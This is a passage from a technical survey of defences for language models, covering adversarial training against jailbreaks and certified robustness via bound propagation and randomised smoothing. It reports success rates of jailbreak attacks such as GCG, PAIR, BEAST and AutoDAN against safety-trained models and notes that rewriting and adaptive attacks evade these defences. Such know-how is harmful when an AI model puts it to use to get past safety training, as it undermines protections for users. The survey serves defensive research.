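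The regulariser worked best on Vicuna, where it recovered most of the lost usefulness with a small rise in successful attacks. It also helped Mistral-7B, but that model still lost most of its comparisons. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the success rates of all six attacks, but the win rate fell by about two points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell by another 16 points. GCG became slightly less successful, but the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

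It is unclear how much of Vicuna's recovery the regulariser caused. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in ordinary CAT but only 0.1 in the version with the regulariser. Lowering this weight should by itself leave a model more useful, so it may explain part of the recovery. When they varied the regulariser's strength, β, from 0.2 to 1.0, Vicuna's win rate moved between 57% and 70% without a clear trend. Even the weakest regulariser gave 59.0%, far above the 36.7% for ordinary CAT. A run with the lower safety weight and no regulariser would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

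The experiment also offers little support for the theory. The regulariser brought the singular values only modestly closer together, as Fu and Wang acknowledge. They also trained Vicuna with radii from 0 to 0.1. The most visible damage from a larger radius was a rapid drop in the CAT models' usefulness on ordinary requests, which the theorem does not cover.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT counts every harmful request in a batch equally, so a few requests on which the model still fails can disappear in the average. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), the researchers introduce WARDEN, which leaves the attack unchanged and gives these requests more weight. It considers every way of reweighting the batch that stays within a set distance of equal weights, and trains the model on the worst one. In the version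 they test, with ℓᵢ for the safety loss on request i, the average over n requests becomes

τ · log [(exp(ℓ₁/τ) + … + exp(ℓₙ/τ)) / n],

plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Each request then influences training in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. Equal weighting gives the fourth a quarter of the total weight. With τ = 10 it gets 29%, and with τ = 1 it gets 71%.

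Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of setting τ on Mistral-7B with CAPO, and the choice made a large difference. Average attack success was about 21% when they solved for the best value at every step, 37% when the value was learned gradually, and 54% when it was fixed. The fixed value was worse than using CAPO without any reweighting, which gave 44%.

On Zephyr-7B, the version that solves for τ reduced CAPO's average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues include this drop in their results table but don't discuss it. They do discuss a similar case on Llama 3, where the version that learns τ reduced CAT's attack success from 6.25% to zero and the share of harmless requests answered from 100% to 65%.

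Other combinations did not have this drawback. Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Mistral-7B reduced attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Adding it to MixAT on Llama 3 reduced average attack success from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%. Each of these tests used 40 requests, so the Llama 3 improvements amount to three fewer successful GCG attacks and four more harmless requests answered.

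### How much do the attack lists leave out?

Zhang and colleagues tested their models with direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from existing jailbreaks. They left out PAIR and similar attacks that rewrite the request, although CAT is weakest against these. This helps explain why two studies report very different results for the CAT version of Zephyr-7B that CAT's developers released. Zhang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 5%. Dékány and colleagues, who included three rewriting attacks, found that at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests. Part of the gap arises because Dékány and colleagues counted any success instead of averaging, but each of the three rewriting attacks alone succeeded on at least 40% of requests.

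Results can differ between studies even for the same attack. Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests against Llama 3 after CAT, while Fu and Wang found 5% for Llama 3.1. The studies used different model versions, training methods and attack setups. A low figure for PAIR in one study is therefore weak evidence that another version of the attack would fail too.

Averaging over repeated attempts also hides some risk, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. GCG's average success rate against Vicuna after CAT was 12.6%, but it was 31% when Fu and Wang counted an attack as successful if any of five replies was harmful.

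The large differences are still convincing. At least one attack broke the original Zephyr on 100% of requests, compared with 15% (6 out of 40) after MixAT training. The 95% confidence interval for the 15% figure is about 7% to 29%, well below the original model's rate and below CAT's. But the interval applies only to new requests under the same attacks. Attackers can also study a defence and design an attack for it, and Xhonneux and colleagues cite work in which such adaptive attacks succeeded nearly every time against widely used models.

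## How can a guarantee be computed through the layers of a network?

A model trained on perturbed embeddings can withstand every attack in a test and still fail against the next one. A guarantee has to cover the whole perturbation set at once, so a verifier passes the set through the network layer by layer. The exact set becomes too complicated to describe after a layer or two, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler shape and passes that shape to the next layer. If every point in the final shape gives the right answer, so does every input in the perturbation set.

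### Intervals through a linear layer and a ReLU

The shape that takes the least computation is a box, which interval bound propagation uses. The method keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number the network computes, and calculates each layer's bounds from those of the layer before.

A linear layer computes sums of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Such a sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The opposite choice gives the largest value. In the four-word example from earlier, the box around "good", "great" and "fine" runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in v₁ and from 0.1 to 0.5 in v₂. The score 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.8 therefore lies between

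2 × 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.1 and 2 × 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 1.5.

Many networks apply a ReLU between linear layers, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier can apply it to the two bounds. An interval from −0.1 to 1.5 becomes one from 0 to 1.5.

All three words score at least 0.3, but a lower bound of −0.1 can't prove that they score above zero. The bound is this low because it also covers the corner of the box that matches no word.

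Deeper networks add another kind of slack, because separate intervals don't capture how numbers vary together. Suppose one layer computes a = v₁ + v₂ and b = v₁ − v₂, and the next computes (a + b)/2, which is v₁ again. In the same box, v₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and v₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, so a lies between 0.7 and 1.7 and b between 0.1 and 1.1. The interval computed for (a + b)/2 is then 0.4 to 1.4, which is wider than the true range of v₁. Its lower end is too low because it combines the smallest a, which requires v₂ = 0.1, with the smallest b, which requires v₂ = 0.5.

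After these two layers, both intervals are 1.0 wide, and each further pair of such layers doubles their width. After 12 layers, each interval is 32 wide, even though the two numbers have not changed.

Trained networks show the same effect. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues passed intervals 0.02 wide through a two-layer transformer with only 1,218 parameters. The output intervals were 63.8 wide on average, compared with 0.49 for a more careful method described below.

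### Training a network to suit the bounds

One way to deal with the slack in the bounds is to change the network by including the bounds in its training loss, as two groups did for text in 2019.

Jia and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two losses,

(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over the box),

where κ is between 0 and 1. In the example, training would see the score of −0.1 as well as the score of 1.0 for "good", and would adjust the weights to raise both. It could lower the weight on v₂ to zero, for instance. The score 2v₁ − 0.8 is 1.2 for "good", 1.6 for "great" and 0.4 for "fine", and its lower bound over the box is also 0.4, so the proof succeeds. But the new classifier can no longer use v₂, the coordinate that separates "bad" from the other three words. Training of this kind favours networks that are easy to bound, and these may have to ignore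 useful information.

Training is difficult when it starts with the full boxes, so Jia and colleagues first shrank them towards the original words, then gradually enlarged them. At half size, the box around "good" runs from 0.8 to 1.1 in v₁ and from 0.15 to 0.35 in v₂. The original score, 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.8, is at least 1.6 − 0.35 − 0.8 = 0.45 in this box, which is enough for a proof without changing the weights.

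The networks were small. For IMDB film reviews, one network averaged the word vectors and passed the result through two layers. The others first ran a convolutional or recurrent network over the words. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. One of the two SNLI networks used a simple form of attention.

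The table shows accuracy when an attacker searches for harmful substitutions.

| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35% | 71% |
| With interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

These figures measure empirical robustness, which certified accuracy can't exceed. Wang and colleagues report a slightly higher certified accuracy for box-based training on IMDB, but that figure comes from a separate comparison. On SNLI, adding altered texts to the training data worked almost as well as training with the bounds, but it worked far worse on IMDB, probably because a random sample covers a larger share of the variants of one sentence than of the 10³¹ variants of a typical review.

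The other group, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), limited the number of substitutions. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, an attacker can replace at most δ words with synonyms, or make at most δ typing errors. A box around all the substitutes is too loose for this limit, because it includes inputs in which every word has changed.

One method starts with the texts that differ from the original in one place and moves each δ times as far from the original. The convex hull of these points and the original contains every text with up to δ changes. For a sentence of 20 words with 8 synonyms each, the hull has 161 corners.

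Suppose a text repeats "good" 20 times and its total score is the sum of the word scores. Replacing "good" with "fine" lowers the score by 0.7, so three replacements lower it by at most 2.1. The hull for δ = 3 gives exactly this bound, while boxes would let all 20 words fall from 1.0 to −0.1, a total drop of 22. The hull is less exact when some words have milder synonyms than others, because it counts the worst single replacement three times.

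Huang and colleagues also delay the switch to intervals by passing every corner of the hull through the first layer before taking the smallest and largest value of each number. For the single word "good", this gives a score between 0.3 and 1.1 instead of −0.1 and 1.5, and the proof succeeds. Jia and colleagues use the same idea when they apply a small layer to each word before computing its box. Both methods rely on the fact that a verifier can process words individually until the network combines them.

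From the second layer on, the method is ordinary interval bound propagation, which requires two passes through the network. For example, the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors, even if each wrong letter must be next to the right one on the keyboard. A computer can check these variants individually, but their number grows exponentially with δ, the number of errors allowed.

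Huang and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network on film-review sentences and news articles. Training began with the ordinary loss alone and ended with three quarters of the weight on the worst-case loss. They report that ordinary accuracy hardly changed, while the share of texts they could verify rose considerably. They chose a shallow network because it is easier to train this way.

Changing the embeddings can shrink the box before it enters the first layer. The training by Wang and colleagues does this by pulling synonyms together, which raises certified accuracy without a tighter propagation method. If it moved "great" to (1.1, 0.35) and "fine" to (0.8, 0.15), the full box would be the half-sized one above, and its lower bound would be 0.45. Smaller boxes also help at every later layer, because halving the input intervals of a linear layer halves its output intervals.

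### Why attention is harder to bound

Interval bound propagation suits networks that mostly compute sums with fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. To compute each attention score, it multiplies the entries of a query vector, which comes from the position gathering information, by the matching entries of a key vector, which comes from the position supplying it, and adds the products. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for such tests, each score is the sum of 64 products.

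Suppose a perturbation x between −0.5 and 0.5 raises an entry of the query and lowers the matching entry of the key:

q = 1 + x, k = 1 − x.

The product is 1 − x², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that q and k each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so its bounds on the product are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This interval is eight times as wide as the true range.

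The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, creates another dependency because the weights must add up to 1. Jia and colleagues bound a weight from above by setting its own score to its upper bound and all other scores to their lower bounds. This is the best possible bound for one weight, but bounding each weight separately ignores their fixed sum. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the weights of three positions lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The lower bounds already add up to 1, so only one set of weights is possible, but the separate intervals allow a total of up to 1.6. If the value at every position is 10, the weighted sum is always 10, but the intervals give a range from 10 to 16.

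Layer normalisation loosens the bounds most. It shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which involves dividing by the original standard deviation. If the input intervals are wide enough to allow a standard deviation near zero, the computed output intervals can become extremely wide. Zhang and colleagues found that intervals passed through this step in BERT-tiny became about 10¹⁵ wide. Yet no entry of a normalised vector with d entries can exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude, which is about 11.3 for BERT-tiny's 128 entries.

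### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Both main alternatives to intervals track how each number depends on the input. With linear bounds, the verifier stores two linear functions of the input for each number, a lower bound and an upper bound. In the example with a and b, both functions for (a + b)/2 reduce to v₁, so the bounds are exact.

Products need an extra step because they aren't linear. Shi and colleagues found suitable linear bounds for transformers in 2020. The upper one follows from the fact that q is never below its lower bound q_L and k never above its upper bound k_U, so

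(q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75, or 1.25 + x, which is at most 1.75. The corresponding lower bound is 0.75, the true minimum. The interval for the product therefore shrinks from 0.25–2.25 to 0.75–1.75, which is still wider than the true range of 0.75–1.

A zonotope describes all the numbers in a layer with one set of shared factors, each between −1 and 1. Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021. Writing x as 0.5α, the example becomes

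qk = (1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.5α) = 1 − 0.25α².

The terms with α cancel because both numbers use the same factor. A zonotope can't represent the remaining α² term, so the verifier replaces −0.25α² with −0.125 + 0.125β, where β is a new factor. This gives the correct range, 0.75 to 1. But β is independent of α, so if a later layer adds 0.25α² from another product, the two terms don't cancel in the zonotope as they should. Each replacement adds a factor and some slack, so long chains of layers remain a problem.

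### Tightening the linear bounds

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on the product. The argument above works equally well with the opposite bounds, q_U and k_L, and gives

qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

In the example, this is 1.25 − x. Both upper bounds hold at every x, so the smaller of the two does as well, but this minimum isn't linear. If the bounds are a and b, Liu and colleagues write their minimum as a − ReLU(a − b), so the methods researchers have developed over years for finding good linear bounds on ReLUs now apply to attention too.

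In practice, the result is a mixture of the two bounds,

(1 − t)(1.25 + x) + t(1.25 − x), with t between 0 and 1.

The method of Shi and colleagues always uses t = 0, which gives a bound of 1.75. With t = 0.5, the bound no longer depends on x and falls to 1.25, which leaves a third of the slack at t = 0.

One version of the new method picks t = 0 or t = 1 by comparing the areas between the ReLU's upper and lower bounds. This doesn't help in this example, because both choices give 1.75. The other version adjusts every t in the network with gradient steps, as in ordinary training, until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

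Liu and colleagues tested both the rule and the optimisation on 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers of one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. For each task, they looked for the largest radius they could certify around one word. With one layer, the new methods did about as well as the old one. With six layers, the rule certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large, and the optimisation up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the best improvement was about 2.7 times. The rule sometimes did worse than the old method, and the optimisation did worse on one task.

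The problem was easier because the attacker could perturb only one word, and the radius limited the sum of the absolute changes to the entries of that word's embedding (the ℓ1 norm). Under this limit, an attacker who changes many entries can change each only slightly. The classifiers with one to six layers also left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, which is the step that produced intervals 10¹⁵ wide in BERT-tiny.

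### Polynomials instead of linear bounds

Zhang and colleagues use a constrained polynomial zonotope, a shape whose description can include products of factors as well as the factors themselves, so 1 − 0.25α² stays as it is. The description can also include equations that the factors must satisfy, such as the requirement that attention weights add up to 1.

Bounding each term separately gives a bound on the whole polynomial. A square lies between 0 and 1, and a product of two different factors lies between −1 and 1. In the example, this gives an upper bound of exactly 1. The method can overestimate the polynomial's range when there are many mixed terms, but on small models the bounds for the first attention layer almost always matched what the strongest attacks could achieve.

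Multiplying polynomials exactly takes a lot of computation, because the product of two polynomials with 100 terms each has 10,000 terms. Passing the shapes through one layer after another also makes the bounds looser. On a four-layer test model, this approach certified only 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues therefore skip the intermediate layers. They treat everything before the layer of interest as a single function f and approximate it near the original input x₀ by

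f(x₀ + r) ≈ f(x₀) + J·r,

where J, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each output changes with each input. An error term has to cover the difference between this approximation and the real function. On the four-layer model, the certified share rose to 95.0% in the third layer and 85.0% in the fourth.

For larger models, the size of J becomes a problem. J has one column for each number in the input, and an 8-token input to GPT-2 small has 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers. Zhang and colleagues keep the 128 largest columns and add the rest to the error term, which widens the bounds.

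The table shows their main results. "Top attention" means that an attention head gives the most weight to the same position throughout the region, and a dash means there is no comparable result. The ceiling is the share of cases where random sampling and gradient attacks found no counterexample, so the true share can't be higher. The perturbations apply to every token at once, each within an ℓ∞ ball far too small to contain a second token.

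| Model (parameters) | Property | Radius (ℓ∞) | Certified | Linear bounds | Intervals | Ceiling | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4M) | Top attention, layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| BERT-tiny (4.4M) | Output label | 0.002 | 95.0% | – | – | 98.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Top attention, layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | about 5 |
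| GPT-2 small (124M) | Top attention, layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | about 22 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Next token | 0.001 | 92.0% | – | – | 96.0% | about 22 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Next token | 0.002 | 40.0% | – | – | 90.0% | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | Top attention, layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | about 2,700 |

The method quickly reaches its limits on GPT-2 medium. The result comes from three inputs of eight tokens, each of which took about 45 minutes, and it covers only the second of 24 layers, not the token the model produces. Doubling the radius reduced the certified share to 13.5%, while the ceiling fell only to 83.1%. The method kept just 128 of 8,192 columns for this model, so the bounds, rather than the model, probably account for much of the gap.

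Even the times for GPT-2 small are uncertain. The main results give about 22 seconds for the second layer, but the appendix gives about 130 seconds for the error term and another 90 for the certificate.

Linear bounds usually do better than plain intervals, but they do worse on GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues explain that linear bounds treat each of the 64 products in a score separately and add up the slack, whereas their interval calculation first combines the weights of all 64 products, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel. The interval results for BERT-tiny also look better than intervals alone would allow, because all the methods started from the same zonotope around the first layer's output and intervals only had to handle the attention that followed.

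For the next-token results, the model must rank the same token above 50,256 others. Zhang and colleagues compute the Jacobian for the 20 most likely tokens and use a cruder bound for the rest. At a radius of 0.002, the predicted token stayed ahead of the other 19 in 45 of 50 cases, but the cruder bound reduced the number of certificates to 20.

### Is the error term really a bound?

Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound, meaning that no perturbation in the region can break them. Soundness requires an error term at least as large as the worst error anywhere in the region. They estimate this term by computing the Jacobian at 30 sampled points, taking the largest deviation from J, and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. But the largest deviation in a sample can be smaller than the largest in the region by any amount, so no fixed factor can guarantee that the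 error term is large enough. The cruder bound for the remaining tokens uses a similar estimate from 20 samples.

In the researchers' own tests, attacks broke two of the GPT-2 certificates computed with a safety factor of 1.5. The researchers raised the factor to 2, and the certified share at the largest radius fell from 54% to 40%. They then found no broken certificates among 150 combinations of input and radius for GPT-2 or 300 for BERT-tiny. But the GPT-2 check appears to use the same inputs on which the factor of 1.5 had failed. The 450 combinations also come from only 150 different inputs, and finding no failures in a sample of that size is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

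Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a guaranteed error term, based on how much each layer can stretch its input. On the four-layer test model, their sampled estimate of the error term was never more than 1.33% of this guaranteed value. This comparison shows only that the estimate is small, though they take it as evidence that the estimate is safe and say that soundness is "preserved by construction". Using the guaranteed value would make the certificates sound, but the error term would be at least 75 times as large, and few of the certificates would probably survive.

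Some results also conflict directly with the claim. In the fourth layer of the test model, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85.0% of 40 cases, but only 80.0% withstood attack. If both figures count the same cases, attacks succeeded on at least two certified cases.

The conflict is larger in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the most-attended position keeps at least 20% of a head's attention. At a radius of 0.005, they certified this for 85.4% of 480 cases, but it held under attack in only 44.8%. They attribute a similar gap at a smaller radius to attacks disrupting attention in certified cases, but a sound certificate rules that out. The first-layer results don't use the sampled error term, so there must be another explanation, such as a mistake in the bounds or different definitions of success for the certified and attacked rates.

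The output results for BERT-tiny and GPT-2 are therefore better described as carefully tested estimates than as proofs. The calculation for top attention in the first layer has a firmer basis, because it needs no sampling and its certified shares stay below the ceiling.

### A bound with a known error

When a verifier certifies 41.1% and attacks leave 90.9% intact, either the verifier's bounds are loose or the attacks are weak. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far such a bound can be from the true value, one attention head at a time.

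The analysis begins with what makes the problem hard. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query can vary and every token lies in a box, even with two tokens. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the vectors grow longer. The softmax is not to blame. With a fixed query, the head's output in a chosen direction is

(e^s₁·h₁ + … + e^sₙ·hₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ),

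where sⱼ is the score of token j and hⱼ is the value the head reads from it. The output exceeds some number R exactly when

e^s₁·(h₁ − R) + … + e^sₙ·(hₙ − R) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so the worst choice at each position does not depend on the choices at other positions. A verifier can find the worst case by adjusting R.

By the same reasoning, a single attention head is easier to verify for lists of substitutes than for boxes, because for each possible query the verifier can consider the substitutes one position at a time. Continuous regions made whole networks manageable, but they make this easy single-head problem hard. The advantage of lists is lost at a second attention layer, where the vector at each position already depends on many words.

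For continuous regions, Ataei uses conic programming, a form of optimisation in which efficient algorithms can find the best solution. This method handles the scores and the values together, because bounding operations one after another loses accuracy when their effects cancel. For example, if one operation contributes x² and another −x², with x between −1 and 1, their separate maxima are 1 and 0. Adding these gives an upper bound of 1, although the sum is always 0.

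The limit on the new bound's error shrinks with the square of the radius. Halving the radius roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the error limit to a quarter, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that movement. With intervals, the error and the movement both halve, so a smaller radius never improves the relative accuracy.

On every attention head of GPT-2 small, Ataei found that the conic bound was tighter than the one from CROWN, a standard method based on linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover perturbations to the vectors each head reads after layer normalisation, so a guarantee about the model's input or output would still need bounds for the steps before and after the head.

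### Uses, and the limits of scale

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* applies formal verification of transformers to fairness and toxicity detection. A fairness certificate is meant to show that a model's output stays the same when terms for men and women are swapped. For toxicity, the aim is to prove that a detector still flags a toxic text after an attacker replaces some of its words.

Fairness and toxicity certificates need different regions. A text with three gendered words, each with two forms, has only eight versions, so one can check fairness by running the model on all eight, without computing bounds. A certificate over embeddings becomes useful when many other words can vary as well, and its region must contain both "he" and "she" to be evidence of fairness. The region for a toxicity certificate must include the substitutes an attacker would choose but exclude harmless words, which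 is the same difficulty that antonyms cause.

For larger models, verifiers handle one part at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked networks trained to imitate part of a language model with features people can label. They wanted to bound the difference between the imitation and the original when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Ideally, they would have passed the convex hulls of the synonyms' embeddings through the model. They state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they instead built a region at each layer from the hidden states of altered inputs.

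Each of those proofs holds only for the region at its own layer, which may not contain the hidden states of every combination of synonyms. Training helped considerably, as it had for the small classifiers of 2019. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one imitation of GPT-2's sixth layer with the bounds included in the loss, the largest difference they could not rule out fell by about 90%.

The next-token certificates for GPT-2 small cover all 12 layers, which seems to contradict the remark about scale, but they depend on the sampled error term. When a verifier has to bound every step rigorously, the slack in its bounds still grows with depth. The 2026 methods reduce this slack but don't remove it.

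Better bounds also can't certify a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym from a standard dictionary, and the model's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Some of those synonyms may not have fitted the sentence, but in these cases no method can prove that the prediction stays the same across a region that contains both wordings.

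## How does random noise on embeddings give a guarantee?

Bounds computed layer by layer become looser as a network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of one input and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, small changes to the input provably can't change it. The method needs thousands of runs per input, and its guarantee applies to the most common answer, not to the answer from any single run.

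### From counted answers to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate in 2019 for image classifiers, and it applies to any vector of numbers. For a text, the vector e consists of all its token embeddings joined end to end. The steps are:

1. Add an independent random number to each entry of e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and run the classifier on the result.
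2. Repeat this many times and count the answers. The most common one is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above 0.5, no change to e with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose 9,923 of 10,000 noisy copies of a film review get the label "positive". With 99% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least about 0.99, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

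Suppose an attacker shifts e by a vector r of length D. The noisy copies of the original text form a cloud centred on e, and those of the altered text form a cloud of the same shape centred on e + r. The classifier labels at least a fraction p of the first cloud correctly, and the radius depends on how low that fraction could be in the second cloud.

Neyman and Pearson answered this question in 1933, in work on statistical tests. The worst possible classifier is right only at the points that are relatively more likely to come from the first cloud than from the second. For two normal distributions of the same shape, these points all lie on one side of a flat boundary at a right angle to r. To include a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from e in the direction of r. Seen from e + r, it is D/σ standard deviations closer, so the classifier is still right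 on a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

of the second cloud. This stays above one half as long as D is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Chen, Wei and colleagues used the same expression to estimate which token swaps a model tolerates, but with noise on the parameters.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius for the whole sequence is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If each replacement moves a token's embedding by 0.4, the certificate covers eight replacements, which have a combined length of 0.4 × √8 ≈ 1.13, but not nine, which have a combined length of 1.2. If each replacement moves the embedding by 1.5, the certificate doesn't cover even one.

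The number of samples limits the radius. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 samples and 99% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is only 0.9995, so the radius can't exceed 3.3σ. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit to just 3.9σ.

### Noise much larger than the certified change

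A token embedding in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers. With σ = 0.5, the noise on each token has a typical length of 0.5 × √4096 = 32. The largest change the example certificate allows for the entire sequence is 1.16, so the noise on one token is about 27 times as long. For a 20-token text, the noise has a total length of about 143. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula for the radius, but the classifier has to give the right answer on 99% of these very noisy copies.

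The noise does somewhat less damage than its length suggests, because random noise is nearly at a right angle to any particular direction. Along the line from a token to one of its neighbours, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A noisy copy is nearer to the neighbour than to the original token if the noise moves it more than halfway along this line. That happens 34% of the time for a neighbour 0.4 away and 7% of the time for one 1.5 away. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If 32,000 other tokens were all 1.5 away, on average about 2,100 would be nearer to the noisy vector than the correct token is.

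A certificate for word replacements requires some of this confusion. If p is 0.99 and the radius covers replacing one token with another, then at least 12% of the noisy copies of the first token are nearer to the second. The classifier must therefore give the right answer even though it often can't tell the two tokens apart, which is the wrong requirement if the tokens are antonyms.

Increasing the noise enlarges the radius only if p does not fall too far. A classifier with p = 0.9999 at σ = 0.1 has a radius of 0.37. If p falls to 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the radius grows to 1.16, but if p then falls to 0.8 at σ = 1, the radius shrinks to 0.84. No single noise level is best for every radius, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026), which works on images, adapts the noise to each input. It reports relative gains of 15.6% to 20.0% over earlier input-adaptive methods at radii between 0.5 and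 1.0.

Noise can also make text classifiers less accurate. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise with σ = 1.5 to BERT's 768-number vectors, which gives a noise length of about 42 per token. The classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 50%, no better than guessing. It rose to 84% when they trained the classifier first with much weaker noise and then at σ = 1.5.

The noise can also differ from word to word. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, start with a standard deviation for each word equal to the distance to its farthest permitted synonym, then let training reduce it. If an attacker replaces m words and word i can move by at most Dᵢ, their theorem requires

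σᵢ ≥ √m · Dᵢ / Φ⁻¹(p)

for each replaced word (in the case of two possible answers). Protecting four words therefore takes twice as much noise per word as protecting one. The paper defines m as the share of words replaced, but it also says that m is 1 for a single replacement, which is true only if m is a count. The formula also can't be used to choose the noise in advance, because p depends on the noise.

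The experiments measure accuracy under attack, so they show empirical robustness. On IMDB, a small convolutional network kept between 80.6% and 85.1% accuracy under five attacks, outperforming a network trained with interval bounds. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.2% to around 40% under attacks designed for such models.

### Noise on words instead of vectors

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for discrete tokens. Adding the noise after the embedding lookup solves this, but the certified radius is then a distance in embedding space. Adding noise to the words themselves gives a radius measured by the number of changed words.

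The simplest version hides words at random. Suppose a classifier sees 4 randomly chosen words of a 20-word text, with the other 16 masked. If an attacker replaces d words, the masked text stays exactly the same whenever all d are hidden. The attack can therefore change the answer in at most a share

1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

of the samples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two replaced words the share is 37%, so a classifier with p = 0.99 keeps the right answer at least 62% of the time. For three words the share is 51%, and the guarantee falls to 48%, which is too low.

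This certificate covers replacing any two words with any others, however far their embeddings move. The Gaussian certificate with the same p covered eight moves of 0.4 each, but not a single move of 1.5. With masking, however, the classifier must answer correctly from a fifth of the text. The certificate also covers replacements that reverse the meaning, such as "good" with "bad", where the right answer may change.

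A milder kind of noise replaces words with random synonyms. According to Zhang, Hong and colleagues, SAFER does this with equal probability for each synonym and certifies robustness only against synonym replacement.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) masks words and fills the gaps with similar ones so that a large model reads a complete sentence. But if the filler depends on the hidden word, an attacker who changes that word can also change the filler. The filled-in texts may then differ even though the changed word is hidden, and the counting argument above no longer applies.

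CluCERT also reduces each text to its most important words before adding noise, and computes the certificate for this shorter text. But an attacker edits the full text, and one edit could change which words are kept. A certificate for two changed words in the shortened text therefore does not automatically hold for two changed words in the original.

### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

Text-CRS separates the words from their order, so that one inserted word doesn't count as a change at every later position. It pads each text to a fixed length with zero vectors, then stores the embeddings in one matrix and their order in a permutation matrix.

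To insert a word, Text-CRS changes only one embedding. It puts the word's embedding in one of the padded places at the end, then changes the permutation so the word appears where the attacker wanted it. To delete a word, it replaces the word's embedding with a zero vector and moves that vector to the end. Reordering changes only the permutation, and substitution changes only the embeddings.

Each kind of change has its own noise and radius. The last two columns give certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB, where the ordinary classifier is 91.5% accurate.

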